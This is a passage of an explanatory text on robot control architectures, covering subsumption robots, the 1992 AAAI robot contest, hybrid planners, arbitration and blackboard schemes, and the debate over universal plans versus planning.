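Connell's can-collecting robot, Herbert, was the most ambitious test of subsumption. Its behaviours kept no information for longer than three seconds and sent each other no messages. They coordinated by sensing the physical effects of each other's actions. One behaviour drove Herbert until its arm was in front of a can. The arm's behaviours monitored the wheels and started to reach when the wheels stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke a light beam between its fingers, so a person could also hand Herbert a can.

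Herbert had rules for getting home, such as turning left after going south through a door. It followed one set of rules when its fingers were apart and another when they were around a can. Brooks wrote that to an observer it seemed to be building maps and planning paths, although it did neither.

The accounts of how well Herbert worked are hard to reconcile. Brooks reports that it reliably found cans in some tens of trials, picked them up more than 100 times and navigated for many hours, but he mentions only one occasion when it did the whole job from start to finish. Gat calls Herbert very unreliable and says there is no record of a flawless complete run. Both could be right if the run Brooks mentions was complete but not flawless.

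Some of Herbert's failures were mechanical, because its chips worked loose in their sockets, on average after no more than 15 minutes. If this happened at a constant rate and a full retrieval took ten minutes, the chance of completing one without a loose chip was at most $e^{-10/15}$, or about 51 per cent. So Herbert's failures aren't all evidence against its organization. Gat's report that no later subsumption robot matched Herbert's abilities is stronger evidence.

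Tooth, completed in the summer of 1989, was 30 centimetres long. It searched for polystyrene coffee cups, picked them up and took them to a light bulb that served as a beacon. Its two small processors had about 2,000 bytes of memory each. A year later Rocky III did a similar job outdoors. Gat reports that both robots ran many dozens of trials without failing, but adds that Herbert's task was much more ambitious because it had to find its cans by vision.

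Tooth and Rocky III also had layers, but their higher layers gave the lower ones input or advice instead of overriding them. For example, a higher layer might supply a direction, and the lower one would work out how to go that way without hitting anything.

However, neither robot could take on a different job. To make Tooth collect something other than cups, someone would have had to rewrite its program. Shakey was far slower and needed a far bigger computer, but its operator could change its task by typing a new goal.

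### The 1992 robot contest

In July 1992, planning robots and reactive robots competed before the same judges at the American Association for Artificial Intelligence's first robot contest, in San Jose. *CARMEL vs. Flakey* (Congdon, Huber et al., 1993), a comparison by members of the two top teams, describes three stages of 20 minutes each. In the first, the robots had to roam an arena without hitting boxes or people. The judges dashed in front of them, and some lay down in their way. In the second, they had to find and visit ten poles among the boxes. In the third, they had to visit three of the poles in an order the judges announced just before the start.

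The University of Michigan's CARMEL came first on the combined results of the second and third stages, and SRI's Flakey came second. Two other robots, IBM's TJ and David Miller's SCARECROW, are interesting for their organization. Miller built SCARECROW with his young son, Jacob Milstein.

| Robot | How it chose what to do | Place in stage 1 | Poles found in stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
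| CARMEL | A planning program that called routines for moving and seeing | 3rd | 10, in under 10 minutes | 1st, in just over 3 minutes |
| Flakey | Parallel behaviours, with task programs that switched them on and off | 2nd | 8 | 4th, in about 11 minutes |
| TJ | Subsumption, with a supervising program on another computer | 1st | 3 | 2nd, about 30 seconds behind CARMEL |
| SCARECROW | A nearly random walk, with a record of the last pole and the next | 6th | 7 | Close behind TJ in its heat |

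SCARECROW kept almost no information. It detected obstacles by bumping into them and then dashed off in another direction. Its builders had fitted each pole with a ring of steel wool, which closed an electrical circuit when the robot's antennae touched it. In the second stage it found four poles in the first five minutes and only three more in the next fifteen. For the third stage, its operator entered the required order, and SCARECROW bumped around until it had touched the poles in that order. It was faster than Flakey and Carnegie Mellon's Odysseus. But Congdon and colleagues list Odysseus third and Flakey fourth, so SCARECROW's official place is unclear.

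A random walk could compete here partly because there were only ten poles. If each pole SCARECROW touches is equally likely to be any of the ten, it needs ten touches on average to reach a particular pole, and thirty to reach three in order. A robot with a map needs only three trips, but thirty touches may not take long in a small arena. SCARECROW may also have been lucky in its one scored run. With 100 poles, SCARECROW would need 300 touches on average, while the robot with the map would still need three trips.

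Factors other than the robots' organization also affected the contest results. TJ did badly in the second stage because an electronic component broke, and the smaller robots competed in smaller rings. Sensors made a big difference too. CARMEL's camera could see the poles over the boxes from a distance, so a simple search was enough. Flakey could recognize a pole with certainty only from close by, so it had to explore more cleverly. Congdon and colleagues conclude that good sensors can make up for simple planning, and clever planning for simple sensors.

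Even the two winners did not plan routes around obstacles in advance. Each headed for its destination, dodged whatever was in the way, and used simple methods to get out of dead ends. Wide gaps between the obstacles made this easier. TJ's win in the first stage fits the view that subsumption is good at moving around safely, but for the third stage TJ used the map it had made the day before.

### Objections to subsumption

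Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone experimented with subsumption and published their criticisms in 1991. In passages Gat quotes, they object mainly that the layers are not separate enough. A higher layer that interferes with signals inside a lower one depends on how the lower one works. For example, the cup robot's charging layer might override a wire that carries a compass heading. If a programmer improves the avoidance layer and the wire now carries wheel speeds, the charging layer's messages no longer make sense. Hartley and Pipitone found that even small changes to a low-level behaviour, or to the vehicle, meant redesigning the whole controller.

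Hartley and Pipitone also found communication through the world rarely useful, because very similar situations can call for different actions. Herbert avoided this problem on its way home because the can between its fingers showed which set of rules applied. But the cup robot has no such clue about whether it has already searched a room. Hartley and Pipitone added that ranking one behaviour above another can be artificial, and that the lower one should sometimes win.

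Brooks, by contrast, wrote that his team had little difficulty debugging its robots, since anyone could see at a glance what they were doing. The team built Genghis, a six-legged walker, by adding a new piece of network for each ability without changing the pieces that already worked. But seeing a fault doesn't help much if correcting it means redesigning everything. Brooks's newer programming language dealt with this problem better. It grouped finite-state machines into behaviours that could not access one another's internals, and it could switch whole groups on and off.

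Even so, in 1990 Brooks wrote that his approach would soon have to solve the problem of getting more than about a dozen behaviours to cooperate. In *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*, he also conceded that no robot had yet come close to what many people dreamed of.

The philosopher David Kirsh raised a different objection in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991). He granted that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, provided that perception picks out the features that matter for the task. But he argued that there is a limit to what a creature can do without concepts. The cup robot, for example, can stop for people without any concept of a person, as long as it stops for everything that blocks its sonar. It is harder to see how it could leave a cup alone because the owner is coming back for it, since no simple sensor reading distinguishes that cup from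 an abandoned one.

When people said that his approach could not do some task, Brooks replied that nobody complains that a medical program can't climb mountains. His side, he wrote, was just as entitled to work up to harder problems gradually. This is a good reason to continue the research, but it doesn't show that Kirsh's limit doesn't exist. Toto is better evidence for Brooks, because it had a map and could form expectations without any central symbols. But mapping walls and corridors is much simpler than knowing which cup belongs to whom.

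By then some researchers were putting a planner on top of a reactive system. Brooks rejected this compromise too. He thought the reactive part made these robots perform a little better, but the planner's limitations remained and would show up a little later. He believed his own approach could eventually account for all intelligence, including human intelligence, but called this an empirical question.

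### Why several groups arrived at three layers

In the early 1990s at least three groups, working more or less independently, settled on similar hybrid architectures, in which a slow planner directs a set of fast reactive behaviours. Gat led one group, Peter Bonasso led another, and Connell, who had built Herbert without a planner, led the third. All three designs also had a sequencer between the planner and the behaviours, an arrangement James Firby had already described in a 1989 thesis.

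Gat explains this agreement in terms of the information a robot stores. A world model or a plan is useful only while it matches the world, and both failures of sense-plan-act occur when it stops matching. Brooks's solution was to store as little as possible, since a robot that stores nothing can't have outdated information. But such a robot depends entirely on its current sensor readings. A smooth wall can reflect a sonar pulse away at an angle, so the robot stops detecting the wall and drives into it. A robot that remembered the wall from a second ago could avoid it.

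Gat therefore divides a robot's programs by whether they store nothing, remember the past or predict the future. For the cup robot, the division might look like this:

| Part | What it stores | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Nothing, or something that soon expires | Following a wall, stopping for people |
| Sequencer | Memory of the past | Keeping track of which rooms it has searched, and switching from searching to carrying |
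| Planner | Predictions of the future | Working out that it must charge before the door locks |

The three parts also run at different speeds. CARMEL took about two seconds to process a camera image. At 300 millimetres a second it would have travelled 60 centimetres in that time, so it paused to look. TJ's controller reassessed the situation every 70 milliseconds, during which a robot at that speed moves about two centimetres. In Gat's scheme, the controller has to finish each computation within a short, fixed time. The sequencer may take longer but shouldn't search through possible futures. The planner may take so long that the robot changes its behaviour several times before the planner finishes.

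Gat also asks programmers to write each behaviour so that it detects its own failure, since no behaviour can always succeed. The sequencer can then try something else. Programmers can't always rely on a list, made in advance, of the right behaviour for every possible state, because a robot often can't determine what state it is in.

The groups disagreed about how much authority to give the planner. In Bonasso's architecture, 3T, the planner produces plans and the sequencer carries them out. In Gat's, ATLANTIS, the sequencer has control and queries the planner when it needs information, though it can also request a complete plan.

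Gat's example is Alfred, a robot that competed in the 1993 contest. One event required robots to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it. Alfred had a map of the maze but didn't know where on the map it was starting from. It found a wall and followed it for two metres to check that it was not just a box. Then it kept following the wall, and the sequencer recorded each turn. After every turn the planner compared the record with the map, and once only one place fitted, Alfred knew where it was. It then searched the possible locations of the coffeepot one by one. (Alfred had no sensor that could detect a coffeepot, so someone had to tell it when one was nearby.)

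Alfred was the only robot to complete the event, although its basic behaviours took fewer than 200 lines of code and one person wrote all the software specific to the contest in three days. The planner used simple, exhaustive searches. Gat argues that the sequencer's main advantage is that it lets a very ordinary planner like this control a real robot.

Alfred was not a unified planner, however. A safety routine ran all the time and stopped the robot whenever an obstacle was too close, whatever the planner's current aim. No part of Alfred weighed the risk of a collision against the value of delivering the coffee sooner.

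Gat's argument for the three layers also depends on planners being too slow for the robot's surroundings. If the planner were fast enough, or the surroundings changed slowly enough, the planner could go straight into the controller, and the robot would be back to sense-plan-act. Gat wrote in the 1990s that nobody could build a planner fast enough for realistic surroundings.

### Robots with trained layers

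Robots began learning parts of their organization early. Pattie Maes and Brooks programmed a six-legged robot to learn when to use each of its leg behaviours, using negative feedback from a switch on its belly. After about 20 trials per leg, over a minute or two, it walked steadily. But programmers had written the behaviours, and the robot learned only how to coordinate them. Brooks's laboratory also tried to produce new behaviours by simulated evolution, but failed.

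Engineers can now train both the behaviours and the planner. Helix, which the company Figure introduced for its humanoid robots in February 2025, consists of two neural networks. The larger one interprets camera images and spoken requests seven to nine times a second, and the smaller one turns its output into movements 200 times a second. The larger network is a planner only in a loose sense, since it needn't compare the consequences of different actions. In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, the slower model plans in a more familiar sense. It breaks a job into steps and passes each step in words to a second model, which moves the robot.

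These systems resemble the hybrids of the 1990s, but engineers chose the division between slow and fast rather than leaving it to gradient training. Figure's engineers decided that Helix would have two networks, how large each would be, how often each would run and what would pass between them, and then trained both together. Helix therefore shows that engineers can use gradient training to build both parts of a hybrid, but not that a single network would divide itself in the same way.

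## Arbitration and blackboards

Brooks arbitrated between drives mainly by letting higher layers override lower ones. Other engineers built schemes in which the drives share more information. These are easiest to compare on a single problem.

Suppose a robot is heading for a destination straight ahead when an obstacle appears in its path. It can take any of five headings. The goal drive scores each heading by how well it leads to the destination, and the avoidance drive scores it by how well it keeps the robot clear of the obstacle:

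| | Hard left | Gentle left | Straight on | Gentle right | Hard right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal drive | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Avoidance drive | 1.0 | 0.8 | −1.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Sum | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

### Priority and winner-take-all

Fixed priority uses the least information. If avoidance has priority, the robot turns hard left, because avoidance scores that heading highest. The goal drive's scores make no difference, so the robot would turn hard left even if avoidance scored hard left at 1.00 and gentle left at 0.99. If the goal drive has priority instead, the robot drives into the obstacle.

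Under winner-take-all, each drive also has a strength that varies with the situation, and the strongest drive chooses the heading. Suppose the goal drive's strength is always 0.6, while the avoidance drive's strength rises steadily from 0.2 when the obstacle is five metres away to 1.0 when it is one metre away. The robot goes straight until it is three metres from the obstacle, then turns hard left. This improves on fixed priority because a distant obstacle no longer sends the robot off course. But only one drive's scores count at any moment, so the robot still never chooses gentle left.

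### Spreading activation

*How to Do the Right Thing* (Maes, 1989) describes an agent built from competence modules, with no separate arbiter. Each module is a behaviour that lists the conditions it needs and the results it brings about, much like an action in STRIPS. It also has an activation level, which rises and falls as activation spreads through a network of links.

The current situation activates modules whose conditions hold, and goals activate the modules that would achieve them. A module that can't run yet passes activation to any module that could supply a missing condition. Modules that would undo a goal lose activation. A module runs when all its conditions hold and its activation exceeds a threshold.

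For the cup robot, the goal of having a cup in the kitchen would activate the module for putting a cup down there. That module can't run while the gripper is empty, so it activates the grasping module, which in turn activates the module for approaching a cup. The approach module can run, so the robot sets off. Activation has spread backwards from the goal, as planning does in STRIPS, but the robot hasn't stored a plan anywhere. Maes described the method as fast and robust, while allowing some prediction and planning.

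The method depends on settings such as how much weight goals get relative to the current situation. *Adaptive Action Selection* (Maes, 1991) added a second network to tune them. A harder problem is that the method represents a module as either bringing about a result or not. In the steering example, a programmer would have to decide whether a gentle left turn counts as heading for the destination, and the difference between 0.7 and 1.0 would be lost.

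### Voting over every action

The Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation (*DAMN*; Rosenblatt, 1997) keeps these differences. Every drive votes on every steering command with a number between −1 and +1. A central arbiter multiplies the votes by each drive's weight, adds them up and sends the winning command to the wheels. With equal weights, the robot in the example turns gently left, which neither drive ranked first. Gentle left wins whenever avoidance has between one seventh and five sevenths of the total weight.

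Averaging the drives' favourite headings would also have produced a gentle left turn here, but only by luck. If one drive favoured passing the obstacle on the left and another on the right, the average heading would lead straight into it. Voting avoids this because the arbiter also uses the drives' scores for the headings in between.

DAMN ran on several mobile robots, including road vehicles at Carnegie Mellon. One of its drives was a neural network trained to follow roads. Another could be a route planner, which might vote once every ten seconds while obstacle avoidance voted ten times a second. The planner is only one voter among several, so the other drives can outvote it.

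Flakey, the runner-up in the 1992 robot contest, also scored actions separately for each of its goals. Saffiotti, Helft and colleagues explain in *A Fuzzy Controller for Flakey, the Robot* that each goal's weight depends on the situation. For example, the goal of following a particular corridor counts only when Flakey is near it, which makes the goal a context-dependent drive. Flakey blended its goals smoothly enough that one judge called it the "only robot I felt I could sit or lie down in front of".

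### A shared utility scale

A vote for a heading combines how much a drive values a result with how likely the heading is to produce it. DAMN can also separate the two by having the drives send only the value, or utility, of possible results while the arbiter predicts the results of each heading.

Suppose the avoidance drive assigns a penalty of 20 points to a collision, and the goal drive assigns a detour penalty of 3 points to a hard left turn and 1 point to a gentle one. The arbiter predicts a 90 per cent chance of a collision if the robot goes straight on, 2 per cent if it turns gently left and none if it turns hard left. The expected penalties are 0.9 × 20 = 18 points for straight on, 1 + 0.02 × 20 = 1.4 for gentle left and 3 for hard left, so the robot turns gently left. On a wet floor the robot may slide, which might raise the chance of a collision on a gentle left turn to 15 per cent.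 The expected penalty for that turn is then 4 points, so the robot turns hard left, although neither drive's penalties have changed.

This robot is a unified planner when its rates are fixed and it uses one set of predictions, even if it looks only a few seconds ahead. It would stop being one if the drives' weights changed during a mission, as DAMN allowed.

### Tyrrell's simulated animal

Most robots of the time had only a few needs that could conflict. *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection* (Tyrrell, 1993) compared arbitration schemes on a harder problem, a simulated animal with many needs. The animal had to find water and three kinds of food, keep clean, stay at a safe temperature, avoid cliffs and two kinds of predator, and get back to its den before dark. It often misperceived its surroundings, so it also had to spend time looking around. Its score was the number of times it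 mated before it died.

Tyrrell tuned each mechanism by hand for about the same length of time, then ran it about 1,650 times in each of four versions of the world. Three versions changed how well the animal could perceive, navigate or move, to check that no mechanism did well only because it suited one set of assumptions.

| Mechanism | How it chooses | Average matings |
|---|---|---|
| Extended voting | Combines graded votes from all needs, with allowances for delay and uncertainty | 8.31 |
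| Drives | The strongest need picks its own best action | 6.23 |
| Strict hierarchy | Chooses a need, then a sub-task, then an action, and ignores the rest at each step | 6.11 |
| Reservoirs | The strongest need wins, but urges build up over time | 2.71 |
| Spreading activation | Modules activate and inhibit one another | 0.25 |
| Plain summed votes | Adds up the votes from all needs | 0 |

The voting mechanisms came from a design that Rosenblatt published with David Payton in 1989. Plain addition came last, although it had worked well in the steering example. Nearly every need can give the animal a reason to walk somewhere, but only hunger gives it a reason to eat. If ten needs each add 0.2 to walking and hunger adds 1.0 to eating, walking wins by 2.0 to 1.0. The animal walked constantly and never ate, drank or mated.

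Tyrrell corrected this by reducing votes for actions with distant or uncertain benefits, and by changing the rule for combining votes so that many weak ones no longer added up to a strong one. The extended mechanism could then find compromises. For example, if there was food to the east and west and a hazard to the north-east, the animal could go west to get food and move away from the hazard. An animal that considered only the hazard would run directly away from it and get no food.

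Spreading activation failed for a different reason. When the animal was thirsty and could see water some way off, the drinking module could not run yet, so it passed activation to the module for approaching water. That module passed some activation back to the drinking module, and the two kept strengthening each other. A module for eating food already within reach got no such reinforcement, so the animal would often leave the food and walk towards the water. Tyrrell tried four versions of the network and many settings, but none fixed the problem. Maes had reported good results on tasks closer to traditional planning, where fewer needs compete at once.

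The reservoir mechanism followed the biologist Konrad Lorenz, who compared an urge to water collecting in a tank until something releases it. The level in the tank depended on how long the animal had been hungry as well as how hungry it was now, so the animal sometimes had a strong urge to eat when it needed little food, or a weak one when it was starving.

The simplest mechanism, drives, did surprisingly well. In its first version the animal walked straight past good water unless thirst was already its strongest need. Tyrrell then made the thirst drive's strength

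$$0.95\,(d + d\,s)$$

where $d$ is the shortage of water and $s$ is how clearly the animal perceives or remembers a source of it. With a shortage of 0.4, the strength is 0.38 when there is no known water and 0.76 when water is right there. The animal can now take an opportunity to drink, but it won't drink when it isn't thirsty.

Extended voting produced a third more matings than drives, but more than half of that lead came from one of the four worlds, where it scored 13.38 against 8.78. Tyrrell had also developed the winning extensions. Tyrrell warned that small differences between scores mean little, and the strict hierarchy, for instance, averaged slightly lower than drives but beat them in three of the four worlds. The failures are firmer evidence than the scores because Tyrrell traced each one to a central feature of the design.

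### Hearsay-II and BB1

Sometimes separate processes have to build one answer together before anything can act on it. Hearsay-II, which Carnegie Mellon researchers developed in the 1970s, worked this way to understand spoken questions about a collection of computer science papers, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words.

Its modules, called knowledge sources, each handled one part of the problem, such as finding syllables in the sound, matching syllables to words or checking which words could follow one another. They communicated through a blackboard rather than calling each other directly. The blackboard was a shared memory that held competing guesses about the sentence, each with a credibility rating. If the word-matching source posted "papers" and "Smith" with a gap between them, the grammar source might post "by" for the gap, and the word-matching source could then check that guess against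 the sound.

At any moment, many knowledge sources might be able to contribute. A scheduler rated each possible step and ran the one with the highest rating. The rating depended partly on how credible the guesses behind the step were and how much the step might advance the interpretation. This selection was winner-take-all, but a losing source's earlier guesses stayed on the blackboard, where every other source could use them.

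Steps were hard to rate because their value often depended on what came after them. Checking a doubtful word may be a waste of time unless it lets the grammar source connect two longer phrases. Working in a good order can also require a strategy that lasts for many steps. Hearsay-II, for example, looked for words throughout the sentence before joining them into phrases. A scheduler that rates one step at a time has no obvious place for such a strategy, so programmers had to build it in by hand.

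*A Blackboard Architecture for Control* (Barbara Hayes-Roth, 1985) introduced BB1, a system with a second blackboard for decisions about its own work. Some knowledge sources worked on the problem itself, while others wrote strategies on the second blackboard, such as settling the most tightly constrained parts of a protein's structure first. The scheduler rated every possible step by how well it fitted the current strategy. Changing the strategy was also one of the steps the scheduler could choose.

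BB1 therefore planned how to arbitrate among its knowledge sources. They all worked on whatever problem the user supplied, so their aims did not conflict, and BB1 only had to plan the order of work. An animal that has to choose between food and safety must also decide how much each is worth.

### Blackboards for language models

Researchers have recently revived blackboards for teams of language-model agents. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi and colleagues, 2025) tested one on questions whose answers had to be found in large collections of data files. A main agent posted requests on the blackboard, and agents responsible for different groups of files volunteered when they could help. Usually, a central agent assigns the work, so it has to know in advance what every other agent can do.

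The blackboard team completed between 13 and 57 per cent more tasks than the best alternative, depending on the benchmark and the model. If the alternative completed 30 tasks out of 100, the blackboard team would complete about 34 to 47. The gain in finding the right files was smaller, at most 9 per cent on a measure that combines the share of relevant files the team found with the share of its chosen files that were relevant.

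In *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, Han and Zhang (2025) gave agents with different roles a blackboard, a shared record of all their messages. The system repeatedly chose which agents should act next based on the blackboard's contents, until the agents agreed on an answer. Across tests of general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, it had the best average score of the systems compared and used less text than the others.

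Both experiments support sharing information widely and letting the state of the work determine who acts next. They don't test arbitration between conflicting aims, because every agent in a team was trying to answer the same question.

### Whether separate aims need a common scale

Adding votes makes sense only if a score of 0.7 means as much from one drive as from another. If a programmer multiplies the goal drive's scores in the steering example by ten, that drive's ranking of the headings stays the same, but the sums become 3.0, 7.8, 9.0, 5.3 and 1.9, and the robot goes straight into the obstacle.

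Amitai Shenhav, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that brains must have a common scale for value. *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)* (Hadi, 2026) reports the argument from a seminar. Shenhav accepts that people can value wine for some qualities and food for others, but thinks that one code represents all these values. If entirely separate objectives ran side by side, they would have to meet some very demanding conditions, or the brain would need a homunculus, a little person inside it who decides between them. The homunculus's own decisions would then need explaining. Shenhav proposes that the common scale is how good or bad people expect an outcome to feel.

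At the seminar, Hadi asked whether a network could instead learn to settle into one course of action, with no homunculus. Shenhav replied that it would have to prepare in advance for every combination of surroundings and goals. That might work in an Atari game, but even brushing teeth involves several goals and possible interruptions. This is a good objection to relying on stored solutions in a changing world. Shenhav also concedes, in effect, that a network might manage without a common scale where its training covers the situations it meets.

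An agent can use a common scale without planning far ahead. Shenhav compares the brain to a self-driving car that predicts a short way ahead, chooses a movement, and then predicts again. Individual outcomes can influence behaviour without the brain calculating the value of every possibility.

Some designs need neither a common scale nor a homunculus. Fixed priority needs only a ranking of the drives. A robot can also reach a compromise by letting one drive rule out options and another choose from those that remain. If the avoidance drive rules out every heading it scores below 0.5, that leaves hard left, gentle left and hard right, and the goal drive picks gentle left. Multiplying the goal drive's scores by ten wouldn't change the choice, because the robot never compares them with the avoidance drive's scores. Similarly, each speed behaviour in DAMN set a maximum speed, and the arbiter chose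 the lowest of these.

Choosing by ruling out options gets harder when every option breaks a limit. A robot between a wall and a person may have to relax one of its limits, and a programmer can specify that it should risk the wall first. But the robot would then accept a certain crash into the wall to avoid a slight chance of brushing the person's sleeve, even though the crash is worse. Trading different amounts of harm against each other requires some rate of exchange, at least for the cases that come up.

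Bryson, in *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, tested how far a priority order can go, using Tyrrell's simulated world and the code for his best mechanism. Her agent put escaping from predators first and mating second. Below these came going home in the evening, looking around, and using food and other resources. It followed one branch at a time and ignored much of the available information. Going home and looking around gave way for at least five steps after each turn, so that they did not shut out everything below them. She also ran both agents in worlds with much less food:

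| World | Priority, usual food | Voting, usual food | Priority, scarce food | Voting, scarce food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Changed perception | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| Changed navigation | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
| Changed movement | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |
| Average | 8.51 | 8.31 | 8.32 | 6.08 |

With the usual amount of food, the priority agent won in three of the four worlds, but its overall lead was too small to be statistically significant. When food was scarce, its overall lead was clear. The priority agent was also about ten times simpler, with 26 thresholds compared with the voting agent's 264 weights. Bryson acknowledges that having an earlier result to beat was an advantage. Still, an agent without a common scale had at least matched the best voting mechanism on a problem with many conflicts.

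The trade-offs remained. An agent that flees from every possible predator has little time to mate, but one that flees too rarely dies young. Thresholds determined how certain the agent had to be before it fled, and Bryson set the six most important ones by trying random values in 4,400 trials and retesting the most successful sets. The best set raised the average number of matings by 25 per cent. The number of matings thus served as a common scale for the trade-offs, but it was part of the tuning procedure rather than the agent.

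Arbitration can therefore handle hard conflicts well without being a unified planner. Gradient training could do the same job as Bryson's trials, because it too adjusts many settings to raise a single number. It might produce an agent that balances food against safety sensibly under its training conditions, but has no internal measure of what either is worth and no way to work out a new balance when those conditions change.

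## When stored responses beat planning, and when they do not

Bryson's simulated animal needed thousands of trials to set its thresholds, but could then choose an action with very little computation. Stored responses generally work like this. They take up memory, and the agent has to learn them, or someone has to work them out, first. Planning needs less preparation, but it takes time at every decision and needs a model that predicts the results of actions well enough.

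### The dispute over universal plans

An ordinary plan, like the ones Shakey made, is a sequence of actions from one starting point. *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) proposed storing a reaction for every situation the robot's builders could anticipate. A program would work out these reactions in advance from a goal and a description of the available actions. If someone then moved a block, the robot would look up the reaction to the new arrangement and carry on.

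Ginsberg argued in *Universal Planning* (1989) that a plan that stores a response for every situation would usually be far too big. If a robot senses 20 yes-or-no features, and every combination can occur, there are $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 situations. With 40 features there are about 1.1 trillion.

A table with a row for each situation isn't the only way to store a plan, so Ginsberg also considered circuits of logic gates. Suppose the robot only has to decide whether to act or not. With $n$ features there are $2^{2^n}$ possible plans, because each of the $2^n$ situations can have either answer. A circuit of $g$ gates has $2g+1$ connections to make, two into each gate and one to the output, and each can come from any gate or any sensor. There are also 16 types of two-input gate. To have at least as many circuits as plans, we need

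$$16^g\,(g+n)^{2g+1} \ge 2^{2^n}$$

The number of gates, $g$, has to be about 31,000 for 20 features and about 15 billion for 40. Some plans need far fewer, but most need roughly this many. Making the robot's actions less precise doesn't help, since the calculation already assumes the simplest possible decision.

Searching ahead involves numbers just as large. A planner with four options at each move has $4^{10}$ = 1,048,576 sequences to consider if it looks ten moves ahead, and about 1.1 trillion if it looks twenty ahead. So neither method has an advantage in raw counts.

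### How structure shrinks the numbers

In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) replied that Ginsberg's argument would also prove vision impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. The argument applies to arbitrary functions, but real tasks have regularities that a designer can exploit.

Ginsberg's example of a hard task was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks have more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements. In a day, Chapman wrote Blockhead, a program that copies any stack of blocks it is given. It worked with 45 blocks, which have about $10^{56}$ arrangements, and its decision circuit had just 152 gates.

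Blockhead puts a few markers on its picture of the blocks, and the circuit receives information only about the marked places, so it never represents the whole arrangement. To find the bottom of the stack it must copy, it marks any block, moves the marker down to the table and up again by one block, then jumps right until there are no more blocks. It reads the letter there and marks another block that has the same letter. If other blocks are on top of that one, it puts them on the table one at a time. Then it moves the block into place and goes on to the next letter. It doesn't matter which blocks were in the way, so the circuit needs no information about them.

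The markers also give Blockhead a memory, which a universal plan lacks under Ginsberg's definition. Gat also criticizes universal plans for lacking memory, since what a robot has already done is often useful information.

Blockhead shows that a program can handle a huge number of situations without a huge circuit. But Chapman had worked out in advance which few facts mattered, and the program read the blocks' positions from its own data instead of interpreting real images. Ginsberg had already pointed out that a plan can be small if the sensors provide something close to "take action 1 now", in which case the difficulty has moved into perception.

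Designers also have trouble knowing in advance which facts will matter. Schoppers had imagined a baby wandering about and knocking the blocks over. Ginsberg asked what a person would do if the baby moved the first block every time they fetched the second. They might carry both blocks at once, or lock the baby in the bathroom. The best choice could depend on where the baby is and even whose baby it is. A designer thinking about blocks would probably leave those facts out. Chapman admitted that Pengi, a more ambitious program he had written with Phil Agre, could not cope with some kinds of new situation.

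Variables also make plans smaller. A rule for clearing whatever is on top of block X works for every block, so the plan needs it only once. Schoppers (1994), in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, found that universal plans for $N$ blocks grow in proportion to $N^3$, although there are about $N^N$ arrangements. Going from 10 blocks to 20 makes the plan about eight times bigger, while the number of arrangements rises from $10^{10}$ to about $10^{26}$.

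A bundle of drives can save space too. Suppose the cup robot has 40 yes-or-no features and four drives, each of which uses ten of them. The drives need four tables of 1,024 rows, or 4,096 rows in all, while a single table of all 40 features would need 1.1 trillion. But no drive can respond to a combination of its own features and another drive's. In the corridor, the collecting drive kept sending the robot back towards the person because it had no information about people. Adding that information would take extra features, each of which would double the size of the drive's table.

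Structure helps planners as well. If the four options are steps north, south, east and west on an open grid, the million or so sequences of ten moves end on only 121 different squares, and the 1.1 trillion sequences of twenty moves end on only 441. A planner can keep one shortest route to each square and ignore the rest. In the blocks world, according to *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, finding some plan that works is easy, but finding the shortest is hard in general. The difficulty comes from a type of conflict between goals called a deadlock. Where there are no deadlocks, a simple method finds the shortest plan in time at most proportional to the cube of the problem's size.

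But there is a limit to what structure can do. In *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000) proved that universal plans for the kind of planning problems STRIPS solved can't in general be both small and fast, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Here "small" and "fast" mean that memory and running time grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Dropping either requirement makes the task easy. An enormous decision tree can give every answer quickly. A small program can find the shortest plan from wherever the robot is, take the first step, and start again, though choosing each step may take extremely long. It has to be the shortest plan because a program that accepts any plan might undo its last step each time and go back and forth forever.

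### How often a situation has to recur

Ginsberg accepted that an agent could prepare for every reasonably likely situation, and objected only to preparing for every possible situation. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) described universal plans as a cache, a store of answers that uses memory to save time. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (Ginsberg, 1989) then distinguished plans that cover every situation from caches that cover only some, and treated this distinction as common ground. The designer of a cache has to decide which situations are worth storing responses for.

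Suppose learning a response to one situation takes 50,000 units of computation. Using the response then takes 1 unit each time, while planning takes 1,000. After $k$ encounters, the stored response has used $50{,}000 + k$ units in total and planning has used $1{,}000k$. Planning has still used slightly less after 50 encounters (50,000 units against 50,050), but from the 51st encounter onward the stored response has used less (50,051 against 51,000 at the 51st).

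The 51 encounters must all happen while the response still works. If the office moves its kitchen after every 40 deliveries, learning a fixed route to the kitchen is never worthwhile. But a response that works in ten similar situations needs only 51 encounters in total across all ten.

Most agents face a few situations often and many others rarely. Suppose the cup robot makes 10,000 decisions, in which ten common situations come up 900 times each and 1,000 rare ones come up once each.

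| Method | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Learn a response to every situation | 50,510,000 |
| Plan every time | 10,000,000 |
| Learn responses to the ten common situations and plan for the rest | 1,509,000 |

The mixture uses less than a sixth of the resources that planning alone does, but the robot must recognize which situations are rare. This could be difficult, because a rare situation may look just like a common one. Nils Nilsson suggested that one of the actions in a universal plan could be "plan", and Ginsberg thought that an agent would need such explicit labels to recognize when its stored responses were no longer good enough.

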